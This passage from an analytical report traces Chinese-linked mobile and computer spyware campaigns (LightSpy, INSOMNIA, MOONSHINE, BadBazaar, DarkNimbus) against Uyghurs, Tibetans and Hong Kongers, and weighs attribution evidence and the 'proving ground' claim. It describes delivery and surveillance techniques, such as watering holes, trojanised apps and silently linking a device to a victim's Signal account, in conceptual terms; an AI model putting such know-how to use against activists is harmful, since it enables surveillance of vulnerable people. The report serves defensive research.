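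Pangu Lab, the Chinese research team, had already presented the kernel flaw at security conferences in April and July, so Apple could have learned of it from those talks. The attackers may have learned of it there too, or they may have had it earlier. Either way, they could have obtained it without relying on China's rules on reporting flaws.

The Mac spyware that Google found could take screenshots, log keystrokes, record sound, copy files and run commands. Google thought professional software engineers had written it, and judged the group to be well resourced and probably state-backed. A counter of attempts in the attack code had reached the 200s when Google obtained the Mac exploits. The number of Macs actually hacked was probably lower, but this is one of the few figures for the size of any of these campaigns.

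Google recovered only the first part of the iPhone attack, a browser exploit for a flaw that Apple had fixed in March 2019, so the spyware that the attackers put on iPhones is unknown. The attackers delivered the exploit with code based on the public IronSquirrel project, as Evil Eye had in 2020, but this is only weak evidence that the attacks are connected.

In January 2022, the Slovak security company ESET reported another case. Between 30 September and 4 November 2021, the website of D100, a pro-democracy internet radio station in Hong Kong, attacked visitors' Macs using the same kernel flaw. Apple had already fixed the flaw, so this was an n-day attack. The site installed a different implant, which ESET named DazzleSpy. It could search for and copy files, run commands and give its operators control of the screen. Its error messages were in Chinese, and it converted the victim's clock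 to Shanghai time before reporting to its server. It did not communicate if it detected someone inspecting its encrypted traffic.

ESET noticed that these attacks resembled the 2020 LightSpy campaign, which also used hidden frames and a browser exploit against Hong Kong readers, but could not confirm that the same group was responsible. Later evidence makes this less likely. In 2024 the security company Symantec attributed Macma, the Mac spyware that Google had found, to a Chinese group it calls Daggerfly. Macma and Daggerfly's other programs contained code from the same library, and another Daggerfly tool used one of Macma's servers. No such overlap with LightSpy is known. Hidden frames are a standard method, so the similarity between the campaigns mostly reflects a shared interest in Hong Kong's democracy movement.

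### New systems and victims outside Hong Kong

In 2020 Trend Micro predicted an Android version of LightSpy, because a settings file in the iPhone version pointed to a folder with "android" in its name. ThreatFabric, a Dutch mobile security company, described one in October 2023. The attackers had put it inside a working copy of Telegram, where it could use the app's permissions, as MOONSHINE did inside Facebook. ThreatFabric also found a server holding data from 13 Chinese phone numbers. These may have belonged to victims, but ThreatFabric thought they could equally have belonged to the developers' test phones.

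Arctic Wolf's *LightSpy Returns* reports a new campaign in southern Asia, possibly in India, after a long quiet period. The new version, F_Warehouse, could steal files from Telegram, QQ and WeChat. The report first described the samples as iPhone spyware, but a later correction identified them as Mac programs. The evidence for Indian victims was also weak. It was mainly that someone in India had uploaded samples to a malware-scanning site, which a researcher or anyone else who found a suspicious file could have done.

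LightSpy's spread to other systems is much better documented. SecurityWeek's *LightSpy Spyware Operation Expands to Windows* covers BlackBerry's discovery of DeepData, a modular Windows program from the same developers. Volexity found that DeepData could exploit a flaw in Fortinet's VPN software, then a zero-day, to steal login details for a company's private network. This was unusual for spyware whose best-known victims had been forum readers in Hong Kong, because people seldom have Fortinet accounts except through an employer.

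ThreatFabric found that the iPhone version had also gained more than a dozen new modules, many of them destructive, as SecurityWeek's *Recent Version of LightSpy iOS Malware Packs Destructive Capabilities* reports. LightSpy can now wipe a device remotely, and Antipov points out that this makes it useful for destroying evidence. It would make little sense to wipe the phone of someone the operators still wanted to watch, because the sudden loss of data would probably make the owner suspicious.

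### The 2026 trace to Shenzhen

In August 2026, several news sites reported that researchers had traced LightSpy's operators to China, partly through an order for fried chicken. Dmitry Bestuzhev and Dmitry Melikov of Arctic Wolf presented the original research in a talk at Black Hat USA, a security conference. *China-Linked Surveillance Platform Spans at Least 117 Servers, Targets Routers* (Ticong, 2026) gives the fullest account of it.

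Bestuzhev and Melikov started with a LightSpy server in Beijing that they already knew about. Servers use digital certificates to set up encrypted connections, and people who create many certificates in the same way leave a recognisable pattern. The two researchers searched for this pattern and found at least 117 servers, 33 of them in China. The method is good at finding servers set up in the same way, but it doesn't reveal who is using each one.

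They also identified LightSpy in more than 13 countries, but the news reports don't give the number of people the operators spied on in any of them. SC Media's *Chinese-linked LightSpy spyware expands to over a dozen countries*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, refers to victims across Europe and in the United States, as well as an earlier focus on mainland China.

The main new technique was an attack on routers. Bestuzhev and Melikov confirmed two infections, both on routers made by the Latvian company MikroTik, one in South Africa and one in the Czech Republic. LightSpy can change a router's administrator password, read its stored Wi-Fi passwords and redirect its traffic. The operators can then send a phone to a server they choose without first hacking the phone. Controlling the router is usually not enough to read someone's messages, because most apps and websites encrypt their traffic.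 However, WinFuture's *Spionage-Software LightSpy* (2026) says that a hacked router gives the attackers access to every device on the network. It also mentions infected equipment in various NATO countries, but only one of the two confirmed infections, the Czech one, was in a NATO country.

The operators' control panel had demonstration accounts, billing and separate settings for each customer. Bestuzhev and Melikov concluded that LightSpy is a commercial surveillance service rather than one group's private tool. According to Antipov, its customers in China include businesses, government bodies, military organisations and educational institutions. In 2024, Volexity had judged with medium confidence that LightSpy's developer was a private company working for government customers interested mainly in domestic targets.

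WinFuture and SC Media both say that an operator used the LightSpy panel to place a personal food order, giving a real name and office address. WinFuture names the restaurant as KFC. Neither explains how a spyware control panel could be used to order food. WinFuture adds that the operator forgot to disconnect from an anonymising service, and that investigators matched the panel's internet address to the delivery details. No other report mentions this, and the investigators would presumably have needed KFC's records to do it. A simpler possibility is that the operator had installed LightSpy on a personal phone as a test, and the panel recorded the order along with the phone's other activity.

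The order is strong evidence of where one person with access to the panel worked, but weaker evidence of who made LightSpy, because a service with many customers has many people logging in. SC Media says the order led the researchers to a Chinese contractor, and Ticong traces the development to a private company in Shenzhen. These are probably the same firm, but neither report says so or names it.

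Antipov, by contrast, writes that Arctic Wolf connected the organisers with the Chinese state but could not identify them. These accounts could all be true if the researchers had found the company but not the officials behind it. Arctic Wolf planned to give its data to the FBI, so a fuller account may appear in an indictment.

### DragonEgg, APT41 and the other suspects

Before the Shenzhen finding, researchers had proposed two established hacking groups as the source of LightSpy. Kaspersky temporarily named the attackers TwoSail Junk. Its post, reprinted by MalwareTips, mentions hints of a connection to Lotus Blossom, a long-running Chinese-speaking group also known as Spring Dragon. The hints came from an older backdoor that contacted some of the same infrastructure. Kaspersky was still investigating the connection.

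The case for APT41 is more detailed but has several steps. APT41 is a Chinese group that spies on companies and governments and also steals for profit. In 2020 US prosecutors charged five Chinese nationals over its attacks on more than 100 organisations, including software developers, hardware makers and telephone companies. The attacks also targeted pro-democracy politicians and activists in Hong Kong. Three of the accused worked at Chengdu 404, i-Soon's rival.

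In July 2023 Lookout attributed two Android spyware programs, WyrmSpy and DragonEgg, to APT41. An early version of WyrmSpy used a server that the US indictments had connected to the group. DragonEgg had no such direct connection, but some copies carried the same digital signature as WyrmSpy. Developers sign Android apps with a private key, so a matching signature suggests that the same developer made both programs, or at least that their developers shared the key.

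ThreatFabric then concluded that DragonEgg was LightSpy's Android version, because the two had the same structure, the same pattern of settings and related modules, and the same format for communicating with their servers. It also found that LightSpy and WyrmSpy shared some infrastructure. *Tracking LightSpy*, by the security company Hunt.io, compares the server setups for LightSpy and WyrmSpy. Both used the common web server software Nginx, but in different versions, and each had its own certificate for the control panel. The operators seem to have kept the two systems separate, although the servers were broadly similar.

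| Link | Evidence | What it probably shows |
|---|---|---|
| LightSpy and dmsSpy | Shared domain | The same operators in 2019 and 2020 |
| LightSpy and DragonEgg | Closely matching code and server communication | The same developers; the strongest of these links |
| DragonEgg and WyrmSpy | Shared app signatures | The same developers, or a shared key |
| WyrmSpy and APT41 | A server that US prosecutors connected to the group | Shared operators, at least at first |
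| LightSpy and Lotus Blossom | Overlapping infrastructure | Little so far |
| LightSpy and the 2021 Hong Kong attacks | Similar delivery and victims | Similar interests, probably not the same developers |

The connection between LightSpy and APT41 depends on three of these links, so it is less certain than any one of them. To use invented figures, if the links were independent and 90%, 80% and 80% likely to be right, the chance that all three were right would be about 58%. Candid.Technology notes that researchers studying the Mac version could not definitively attribute its attacks to APT41, despite the earlier work.

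General similarities between LightSpy and other phone spyware add very little evidence of a link between them. Most phone spyware collects roughly the same things, and other programs, including MOONSHINE, also load modules from a server. *Unmasking State Sponsored Mobile Surveillance* (Islamoglu, 2024) lists more than a dozen Chinese phone spyware families that researchers had made public by 2020.

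If LightSpy is a commercial product, APT41 may have been a customer of the Shenzhen company, or some of the same programmers may have worked for both. Either would explain the shared code without making APT41 responsible for the attacks in Hong Kong. Investigators who found a commercial product like LightSpy on a phone also couldn't tell from that alone which customer had sent it. The link with APT41 matters for the proving-ground claim because the group is known to attack technology companies, but no published evidence so far shows it using LightSpy against a technology worker's phone.

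## The turn to older exploits and fake apps, 2020 to 2026

Evil Eye went quiet after Google and Volexity published their findings in 2019, but resumed its attacks within months. From January to March 2020, Volexity found six websites sending a new iPhone exploit to visitors of hacked Uyghur sites, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Threat Actor Targets Uyghurs With New iOS Exploit*. The exploit used a WebKit flaw that Apple had fixed in July 2019 with iOS 12.4. The Hacker News (2020) reports that it worked on iOS 12.3, 12.3.1 and 12.3.2. The group had held unpatched iPhone flaws a year earlier, but now relied on people who had not updated their phones for six months.

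Since then, most of the phone attacks on Uyghurs and Tibetans that researchers have made public have used old flaws or apps that the victims installed themselves.

### The INSOMNIA implant

Volexity named the new implant INSOMNIA. The exploit that delivered it worked in Chrome and Edge as well as Safari, because all iPhone browsers used WebKit.

The developers had corrected the worst mistake in the 2019 implant, which sent everything it stole in plain text. INSOMNIA encrypted its traffic and carried a certificate for checking that it had connected to the right server. Its code was also slightly harder to read. Beer had described the missing encryption in August 2019, so the developers may have read his post, though they could have planned the change earlier.

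As soon as it was installed, INSOMNIA sent its operators a list of every app on the phone. It also took data from two apps missing from the 2019 list. Security Affairs reports that it took data from the email app ProtonMail and images sent through Signal, and that Volexity thought Uyghurs were probably using both apps more. The version sent to Tibetans in 2018 already contained unused code for ProtonMail, which someone had apparently since completed.

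Otherwise INSOMNIA did much the same as its predecessor. MITRE ATT&CK's *INSOMNIA* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of hacking methods, lists the keychain, photos and app databases among the data the malware could copy. The malware still disappeared when the phone restarted. Volexity suspected that the operators had some manual way of keeping access to the phones of people they had confirmed as targets.

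The three vulnerable versions of iOS were current from May to July 2019. The attackers may have written the exploit then, when it would have worked on up-to-date iPhones, and kept using it after Apple fixed the flaw. But Volexity first saw it in January 2020, and they could also have written it later by studying Apple's fix.

### Facebook's action of March 2021

Facebook disrupted the group's use of its platform in March 2021. It blocked the group's web domains, removed its accounts and notified the people it believed the group had targeted. Dvilyanski and Gleicher's *Taking Action Against Hackers in China*, the company's statement, describes the targets as activists, journalists and dissidents, mostly Uyghurs from Xinjiang living in Turkey, Kazakhstan, the United States, Syria, Australia, Canada and other countries, but gives no number.

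The hackers had set up fake news sites with addresses resembling those of popular Uyghur and Turkish ones, and had apparently hacked some real sites too. Some of the pages contained code similar to the exploits that had installed INSOMNIA. On Facebook, the group mostly posted links to these sites. It posed as invented people, such as students, journalists and members of the Uyghur community, to gain the targets' trust first.

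The group had also become much more selective about whom it infected. In 2019 the attackers' server tried to hack any iPhone that loaded the page. By 2021 it first checked the visitor's IP address, operating system, browser, and country and language settings. Checking the operating system and browser mainly saves the attackers from sending an exploit that won't work, while the country and language settings help to show who owns the phone. Dvilyanski and Gleicher don't say which settings the server accepted, but a researcher in California who opened the page on an English-language iPhone might well have seen nothing suspicious.

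These checks addressed the main drawback of the 2019 attacks, in which every extra visitor was another chance of discovery. But they also meant the attackers would miss any Uyghur whose phone had the wrong settings. The checks make later research harder to interpret, since a hacked website can now look harmless to most of the people who inspect it.

The group built imitation Android app stores offering a Uyghur keyboard, a prayer app and a dictionary, each containing one of two spyware programs, ActionSpy or PluginPhantom. Facebook traced some of the group's Android tools to two Chinese companies, Beijing Best United Technology and Dalian 9Rush Technology. It credited the security company FireEye with help on one of them, but published little of the evidence. Facebook described the two companies as probably part of a sprawling network of suppliers, which leaves open whether they knew how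 their customer would use the software.

### Fake apps in community channels

In late 2021, researchers at the mobile security company Lookout noticed a tweet about an English–Uyghur dictionary app that contained spyware. They found that the app belonged to a family of fake apps aimed at Uyghurs, although others had tied it to a hacking group in the Middle East. Lookout named the family BadBazaar and collected 111 versions, the oldest from late 2018. More than 70% of these had appeared in Uyghur-language channels in the second half of 2022.

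Many of the apps were ordinary tools such as video players, battery managers and radio apps, while others were religious. Depending on the version, the spyware could record calls, take photos, track the phone's location and copy documents and chat files. Newer versions downloaded the spying code from the attackers' server only after the user had installed the app, so anyone who examined only the original app would have missed that code.

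Lookout also found more than 50 new versions of MOONSHINE, all from July 2022 onwards. The 2019 kit had broken into the Facebook app through its built-in browser. The new versions were trojanised copies of WhatsApp, Telegram, prayer apps and Uyghur-language tools, and needed no exploit.

Lookout saw these apps spread through Uyghur chat channels. Someone would ask for, say, an offline map, and another member would post an app file. Some added a recommendation, for example saying the app was very convenient in Turkey. A few channels warned members about accounts they believed Chinese state operators controlled, but people generally seemed willing to install what others had shared.

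Uyghurs and Tibetans get used to installing translated copies of popular apps from unofficial sources because the official versions often don't support their languages. OCCRP's *Uyghur-language Apps Riddled with China-linked Spyware, Cybersecurity Firm Says* cites research given to Bloomberg that found spyware in nearly a third of the Uyghur-language Android apps shared on social media. If that is close to right, someone who installed five such apps at random would have had about an 87% chance of getting at least one with spyware (1 − (2/3)⁵). People don't choose apps at random, so this is only a rough guide to how hard the spyware was to avoid.

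MOONSHINE's developers got the Android permissions they needed by adding the spyware to apps that had a good reason to ask for them, such as map apps, which users expect to request the phone's location. The spyware then scored each phone by the permissions it had obtained, so operators could see at a glance what they could collect.

Three of MOONSHINE's control panels listed a total of 635 devices. This is one of the few counts of infected phones in any of the campaigns, but it slightly overstates the number of victims because a handful of the devices were labelled "test".

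In *EvilBamboo Targets Mobile Devices in Multi-year Campaign*, Roxan, Rascagneres and Lancaster (2023) reported for Volexity that the group formerly called Evil Eye was now targeting Tibetans and Taiwanese people as well as Uyghurs. It had begun building its own chat groups in addition to joining other people's. One Telegram channel, which imitated a Tibetan computer-help channel on YouTube, had distributed more than 120 trojanised apps since November 2020. On Reddit, one fake user advertised a Tibetan translation of a map app and another praised it.

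Volexity listed eight such Telegram channels with 9,130 subscribers in total. Three-quarters of the subscribers were in two channels, one about a version of WhatsApp and the other about the map app AlpineQuest. Both apps interest all sorts of people, and some subscribers may have joined several channels or been fake accounts created by the group. In Taiwan, the hackers posted an altered copy of Whoscall, an app that identifies spam callers, on a forum for sharing Android apps. The main thread had over 100,000 views, but views are a poor measure of how many people installed the app. The altered app immediately forwarded incoming text messages to the hackers. Volexity thought they wanted the login codes that many services send by text.

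iPhones were harder to reach this way, because Apple normally lets people install apps only from its own store. Lookout had found a Uyghur dictionary there that sent the phone's identification number, name and iOS version to a BadBazaar server but did no real spying. Volexity then found a link to an app called TibetOne, which Apple had already removed, and judged it probably malicious because every Android app in the same Telegram channel was. That guess held up fairly well. Lookout's *BadBazaar* (2024) confirmed that the spyware had an iPhone version, and a British government advisory of 2025 says that Lookout had identified the TibetOne website as one of its servers.

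### How the fake Signal app copied messages

One of the fake apps, Signal Plus Messenger, let its operators read a person's Signal messages without breaking Signal's encryption. ESET analysed it in 2023.

Signal lets people read their messages on a computer as well as a phone. The computer displays a QR code containing an identification number and an encryption key. The owner scans the code with the phone and taps a button to approve the link. Signal then treats the computer as another of the owner's devices.

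The fake app could link an attacker's device to the victim's Signal account without the victim scanning a QR code, tapping to approve or seeing a notification. The attackers' server could send the app the contents of a QR code from one of their own devices, and the app would then run the same code that the approval button normally runs. Signal would add the device to the account and send it new messages, encrypted as they would be for a real second device.

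ESET never received such a code from the attackers' server, so it did not see them link anyone's account. Its researchers supplied their own code and showed that the method worked. They concluded that the operators probably used it only on selected people, after looking at the phone number, contacts, location and other information the app had already sent.

The attackers could not keep the extra device off Signal's list of linked devices, so a victim who looked there would have found it. ESET told Signal about the method, and Signal replied that a warning in the real app would not help much, because anyone who builds a fake version can remove the warning.

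Signal Plus Messenger was on Google Play from July 2022 until Google removed it in May 2023, about a month after ESET reported it. It had slightly more than 100 installations there. The related FlyGram, based on Telegram, had more than 5,000 before Google removed it some time after 6 January 2021. FlyGram could not read Telegram messages, but it offered a backup service that stored people's contacts, groups and channels on the attackers' server. The server numbered the accounts in order, and the one ESET opened was number 13,953.

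Somebody had posted FlyGram in a Uyghur Telegram group, but the group had only about 1,300 members when ESET wrote, so many of the people who opened backup accounts were probably not Uyghurs. ESET detected the two apps in 16 countries and territories, including Brazil, Ukraine and Yemen. WA SOC's *ASD Publishes Joint Advisory on new Malicious Cyber Actors and Guidance* (2025), a notice from the government of Western Australia, warns that such spyware spreads indiscriminately online and could infect people other than the intended victims, as FlyGram very likely already had.

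### MOONSHINE in WeChat

The original MOONSHINE method, hacking a phone through an app's built-in browser, remained in use. In December 2024 Trend Micro described a group it called Earth Minotaur, which used an updated version of MOONSHINE against Tibetans and Uyghurs. The company had found a server whose operators left their tools and logs exposed. By the time of its report, it knew of at least 55 MOONSHINE servers.

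Earth Minotaur sent people links in chat apps. The logs show that links opened in China were mostly disguised as government announcements, travel information, or news about Covid-19, religion, Tibetans and Uyghurs. Other links led to videos of Tibetan and Uyghur music and dance. People in several countries opened these links at about the same time, which suggested to Trend Micro that the attackers had posted them in group chats.

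After its expiry date, each link led only to the harmless page, so a researcher who received it too late could not obtain the exploit. Before then, the server checked which app and browser version the target was using. If it had a suitable exploit, it used that to replace part of WeChat's built-in browser with a copy containing spyware called DarkNimbus. The target then saw the expected page.

Trend Micro listed eight flaws that the kit exploited. Citizen Lab had already documented seven of them in 2019, and the eighth was from 2020. Trend Micro thought the kit probably also included an exploit for a 2023 flaw, which another company had described in attacks on WeChat.

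Old flaws like these kept working because an app can carry its own copy of a browser. Updating Android or Chrome doesn't update the copy inside WeChat, so someone with a fully updated phone could still be using a browser engine several years old. Some apps also leave the browser's sandbox switched off.

When a target had a newer engine, the server displayed a message that the browser was out of date and offered a download. The download was an older version with the flaws the kit needed, so anyone who installed it was open to attack again.

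DarkNimbus dates from 2018. It can collect contacts, texts and location, record calls and take photos. To read chats, it misuses the Android feature that reads the screen aloud for blind people. The full version does this in apps including Skype and WhatsApp, but the version Earth Minotaur used targeted only WeChat. This fits the logs, in which most victims appear to be inside China.

### Too many names for the same apps

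Researchers have given these programs and their operators a confusing set of names:

| Study | Apps or attack | Spyware | Group named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookout, 2022 | 111 apps, mostly from Uyghur channels | BadBazaar | APT15 |
| Lookout, 2022 | More than 50 apps from Uyghur channels | MOONSHINE | POISON CARP |
| ESET, 2023 | Signal Plus Messenger and FlyGram | BadBazaar | GREF |
| Volexity, 2023 | The same two apps, plus others for Tibetans and Taiwanese people | BADSIGNAL, BADBAZAAR and BADSOLAR | EvilBamboo |
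| Trend Micro, 2024 | Links that attack WeChat | DarkNimbus | Earth Minotaur |

ESET attributed the fake Signal app to GREF, and Volexity attributed the same app to EvilBamboo, both with high confidence. They could both be right if the two names cover some of the same people, or if both groups got the app from one developer. Lookout linked BadBazaar to APT15, a Chinese state-backed group, partly through shared servers, but ESET thought the evidence was too weak to treat APT15 and GREF as one group.

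The best evidence for a common developer is Volexity's finding that the three spyware families it described all contained the same two functions for identifying a phone. The developer had apparently adapted both from public code, but Volexity could not find the pair in any unrelated app. The shared code is weaker evidence that the same people used all three programs.

In April 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, New Zealand and the United States tried to clear up some of this confusion. NCSC UK's *BADBAZAAR and MOONSHINE* (2025) points out that "MOONSHINE" now refers to both a spyware program hidden in apps and a kit that exploits browsers. The kit installs DarkNimbus, a different program from the MOONSHINE spyware. But the control panels for the spyware and the kit share code, so their developers must have had some connection.

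The advisory also points to a possible supplier. A web domain used by DarkNimbus appeared in the settings of other servers, whose login pages had titles such as "Android Remote Forensic System" and "UPSEC Key Person Data Restoration System". According to the trade publication Intelligence Online, UPSEC refers to a company called Sichuan Dianke Network Security Technology. The agencies present this link without vouching for it. The titles sound like products for the police, which would fit a tool aimed at WeChat users in China.

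The agencies found the same invented registration details and computer names on many of BadBazaar's domains and servers. Some of these also appeared on harmless sites. The agencies suggested that a supplier might be setting up servers for the hackers. If so, a shared server would be weaker evidence of a shared operator than researchers often assume.

The advisory is more cautious than most news reports about who was responsible. It says the stolen data would "almost certainly be of value to the Chinese state", but does not say which agency, if any, ordered the spying.

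*Tall Tales* (Brown, Scott and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Citizen Lab now tracks the contractor i-Soon as POISON CARP, its name for the hackers who wrote to Tibetan leaders in 2018. The reason, given in an earlier Citizen Lab report, is that documents leaked from i-Soon tied servers from the group's previous research on Tibetans and Uyghurs to commercial firms working for the Chinese government. This is much more direct evidence against i-Soon than the leaked chats about contest exploits. It still doesn't show that the firm wrote the iPhone exploits, since a contractor can run an attack with tools it bought or received from someone else.

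The advisory's appendix names about 100 apps that the attackers imitated over two years. They include WhatsApp, Skype, the money-transfer app Wise, a Tibetan divination app, several Quran apps, and Ultrasurf, a tool for getting around internet censorship. The agencies advised app developers to support Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages. This would remove one of the main reasons people install altered copies.

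### A text editor and more than 100 phishing domains

Some recent attacks have targeted computers instead of phones. In March 2025 senior members of the World Uyghur Congress, a federation of exile groups based in Munich, received an email that seemed to come from a partner organisation, with a request to test a program for writing in Uyghur. The program was a copy of UyghurEdit++, a real text editor by a developer they knew, with Windows spyware added.

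The spyware was fairly simple. Citizen Lab found that it first sent back basic details of the computer, then waited for its operators to add modules. This let the operators confirm that they had reached a real target before exposing their better tools. The attackers had been preparing for about nine months, having registered a web domain imitating the developer's name at the end of May 2024.

The attack failed. Google had already warned members of the congress about government-backed hacking, and Gmail put the message in the spam folder. Erkin Zunun, one of the recipients, told reporters that its tone and wording had seemed wrong, according to *Cyberattack against Uyghur rights activists shows hallmarks of Chinese repression tactics*, by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). ICIJ was then investigating China's pressure on critics abroad, and 19 of the 105 people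 it interviewed for that project reported suspicious messages or hacking attempts.

Brown and colleagues tracked two groups that tried to break into email accounts from the spring of 2025. The larger group, which they call GLITTER CARP, used more than 100 web domains over nine months to target dozens of people, including Uyghur, Tibetan, Taiwanese and Hong Kong activists and an ICIJ journalist.

The investigation began with Mehmet Tohti, a Uyghur-Canadian activist. In April 2025 he got a WhatsApp message, apparently from a well-known Uyghur film director, asking for his email address. The email that followed invited him to preview a documentary. Tohti checked that the film company existed and clicked the link. It led to a page asking for his Google password, and he closed it. Later he received a fake Google security alert in traditional Chinese characters, which he doesn't read.

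That last mistake is typical of the operation, which combined quite careful impersonation with sloppy mass mailing. In several cases the attackers pretended to be ICIJ staff. They contacted a worker at the Uyghur Human Rights Project over Signal, and a Taiwanese media organisation by email and then through the chat app Line. Some organisations also received links to a program that would have given the attackers remote access to their computers.

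The second group, SEQUIN CARP, concentrated on journalists. It tried to get people to approve an outside app's access to their email rather than hand over their passwords, a method attackers had used on a Tibetan politician in 2019. Approval gives the app an access token that keeps working after the victim changes the password, so the usual advice for a hacked account is not enough.

Brown and colleagues were highly confident that both groups were working at the request of the Chinese government. They thought GLITTER CARP might be a contractor hired just to get into email accounts, while others handled spyware and harassment.

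### Why did the iPhone zero-days disappear from view?

Fake apps were in use before 2020. Check Point Research's *7 Years of Scarlet Mimic's Mobile Surveillance Campaign Targeting Uyghurs* (2022) describes a group that disguised simple Android spyware as Uyghur books, pictures and an audio Quran throughout the period of the iPhone attacks. The first BadBazaar apps date from 2018. The main change after 2019 was that researchers stopped finding the expensive iPhone attacks that had run alongside the cheap ones.

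Faster updates may be part of the reason. INSOMNIA's exploit worked only on people who had ignored several months of updates, a group that keeps shrinking. Earth Minotaur's fake browser update is also a sign that patches were hindering the attackers, who would not have needed it if enough targets already had old software. But updates explain the change much better on iPhones than on Android, where the browsers inside chat apps could stay out of date for years.

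Exploits may also have become more expensive. Apple had added protections that the 2019 chains could not get past, and i-Soon's founders considered iPhone flaws among the hardest to turn into working exploits. But exploits can get cheaper as they pass from one group to another. In 2026 Google described Coruna, a kit with five complete iPhone exploit chains. During 2025 the kit passed from a customer of a surveillance company to a suspected Russian espionage group, and then to criminals operating from China. Google did not know how it had spread but thought there was probably an active market. A Chinese contractor could perhaps have bought older iPhone exploits.

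The cost of the alternatives probably matters more. Brown and colleagues quote i-Soon's price for collecting data from Vietnam's economy ministry as about $55,000. The price of the million-dollar exploit chain once aimed at Ahmed Mansoor would have covered 18 such jobs. A fake prayer app costs far less to make than an iPhone exploit. It also survives a restart, and its victims recommend it to their friends. With 635 phones on three control panels, the people running MOONSHINE had little reason to pay for anything better. This seems the most convincing explanation for the attacks researchers have found.

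There may also be attacks that nobody has found. Since 2019 the attackers have added country and language checks, links that expire, and spyware that arrives only after they have looked at the victim's device. If a well-hidden zero-day campaign has a 30% chance of being discovered, which is a guess, three such campaigns would all go unnoticed about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). Six years without a public case would therefore not be very surprising, even if a few campaigns had taken place.

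Watering holes for iPhones still exist. Google saw Coruna used in watering-hole attacks against Ukrainians. Two weeks after investigating Coruna, the mobile security company iVerify found another kit, DarkSword, with settings for iOS 18.7. Google has linked DarkSword to attacks in Ukraine, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Malaysia.

The closest thing to direct evidence in the Tibetan case is a fake news site that Volexity examined in 2023. One of its articles loaded a script that recorded details of the visitor's device, and later versions of the script could identify particular Apple models. The page also tried to load something from a second address, which Volexity thought probably held an exploit meant only for visitors on an approved list. That address did not respond when Volexity tried it, so the company could not tell whether any exploit there was old or new.

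## Whether tools used on minorities were later used on others

By 2026 researchers had followed some of these tools for seven or eight years, long enough to see where many of them were used next. Their findings can be used to test the claim that minorities served as a proving ground, but that claim has at least three versions, and evidence for one can count against another.

### Three versions of the claim

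The boldest claim is that Chinese agencies target Uyghurs, Tibetans or Hong Kongers in order to test their tools. If so, new exploits should appear against these communities first, then against more valuable targets before Apple or Google fixes the flaws, usually within a few months. The code should be nearly the same in both attacks, and the same agency should be behind them. The reports that exposed the main campaigns did not make this claim.

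Citizen Lab's 2019 warning is more modest. Marczak and colleagues urge phone and app companies to pay special attention to attacks on civil society, because tools "developed and honed" there "put all users at risk". They name no later victim. In this version, attackers spy on minorities to learn what they are doing, and get better at spying as a by-product. Later tools should then contain recognisable pieces of earlier ones, and some of the same programmers or operators should be involved, though the later attacks could come years afterwards.

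A third possibility is that suppliers sell the same tools to several customers, who each choose their own targets. Facebook suggested something similar in 2021 when it described two Chinese developers as probably part of a network of suppliers, and leaked i-Soon contracts show that the firm worked for both the police and the army. If shared suppliers are the explanation, nearly identical code should appear in attacks on otherwise unrelated targets, in no particular order.

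These versions can all be partly true. A contractor could improve its spyware on a police contract and then sell it to an intelligence agency. If hackers deliberately tested tools on minorities first, an attack on a Uyghur website would be an early warning for everyone else. Shared suppliers might give no such warning, because the same exploit could reach an activist and an engineer in the same week.

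### The record of reuse

| Tool | First known targets | Later known targets | What the cases share | Evidence that the tool spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone chain 5 | Visitors to Uyghur websites, by early 2019 | None | Nothing to compare | None |
| MOONSHINE | Tibetan leaders, 2018 to 2019 | Uyghurs, and WeChat users mostly inside China | Seven of the eight listed flaws, and control-panel code | Strong, but the lures were still mainly for Tibetans and Uyghurs |
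| BadBazaar | Uyghurs, from late 2018 | Tibetans and Taiwanese people | Two unusual functions for identifying a phone | Fairly strong for a common developer, weaker for the same operators |
| LightSpy | iPhone users in Hong Kong, January 2020 | People in mainland China, Europe and the United States; routers in South Africa and the Czech Republic | A core program with modules, and similar servers | Strong for continued development, weak for Hong Kong having come first |

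Chain 5 ought to be the best example of attackers deliberately testing a tool on Uyghurs before using it on targets they cared about more, but nobody has reported its use on such targets. If the attackers got its kernel flaw from the Tianfu Cup, they had 66 days before Apple's fix to adapt it, test it on Uyghurs and use it on others. Use after the fix would not prove much, because other people then published exploits for the same flaw.

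Chain 3 is the only iPhone exploit chain that the attackers are known to have used on two groups, and both groups, Uyghurs and Tibetans, were minorities. It is unclear which group was targeted first, because the messages to Tibetan leaders date from November 2018 but nobody has published the date when a Uyghur website first served chain 3.

Hackers used MOONSHINE against much the same communities for six years. If they had been testing it for use on other groups, they would presumably have begun using it on them by then. The use of BadBazaar did spread, but to Tibetans and Taiwanese people, who are also political concerns for Beijing.

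Of these tools, LightSpy expanded the most. Its developers extended it from iPhones to Macs, Windows computers and routers, and a related program stole login details for company networks. If they began with Hong Kong, this fits well with the idea that wider use was a by-product of targeting minorities. But that starting point is doubtful, because the chat apps LightSpy targeted in 2020 suggest that it may have been built for use on the mainland. Its possible link to APT41, a group that attacks technology companies, depends on several uncertain inferences.

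The evidence that tools improved while their operators were attacking minorities is stronger than the evidence that those tools were later used on others. The iPhone implant, for example, improved between 2018 and 2020, but there is no record of anyone using the improved version on a group that Beijing doesn't regard as a political problem.

Activists may also appear to be a tool's first known targets because attacks on them are more likely to be made public. Citizen Lab examines activists' devices and publishes what it finds, while a company that discovers spyware on an employee's phone has good reasons to keep quiet. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that attackers use a tool on activists and company staff at the same time, and that researchers publish 20% of the cases involving activists but only 2% of those involving staff. The public would hear only of the activists 19.6%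 of the time (0.20 × 0.98) and only of the staff 1.6% of the time (0.80 × 0.02). Activists would therefore appear to be the original victims about 12 times as often as staff.

### Would anyone test a valuable exploit on a public website?

A programmer can test an exploit by buying the right iPhones and trying it on them. Whoever wrote the five exploit chains probably did so, since the code supported particular models and iOS versions. Testing an exploit on a public website adds the risk that it will be exposed and lost. If a chain costs V to replace and the chance of exposure is p, the test costs pV on average. With invented figures of $2 million and 20%, that comes to $400,000, about the price of several hundred new iPhones.

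The attackers still put exploits for unpatched flaws on Uyghur websites. The simplest explanation is that Uyghurs were themselves a priority and the attackers badly wanted what was on their phones. This fits poorly with the idea that the attackers were deliberately testing their tools on Uyghurs, which assumes that the more important targets were elsewhere.

MOONSHINE fits the idea of a secret trial even less well, because anyone could download at least half of its exploits, and there is little point in testing those in secret. The flaw in chain 5 had also already been exploited in front of an audience at the contest.

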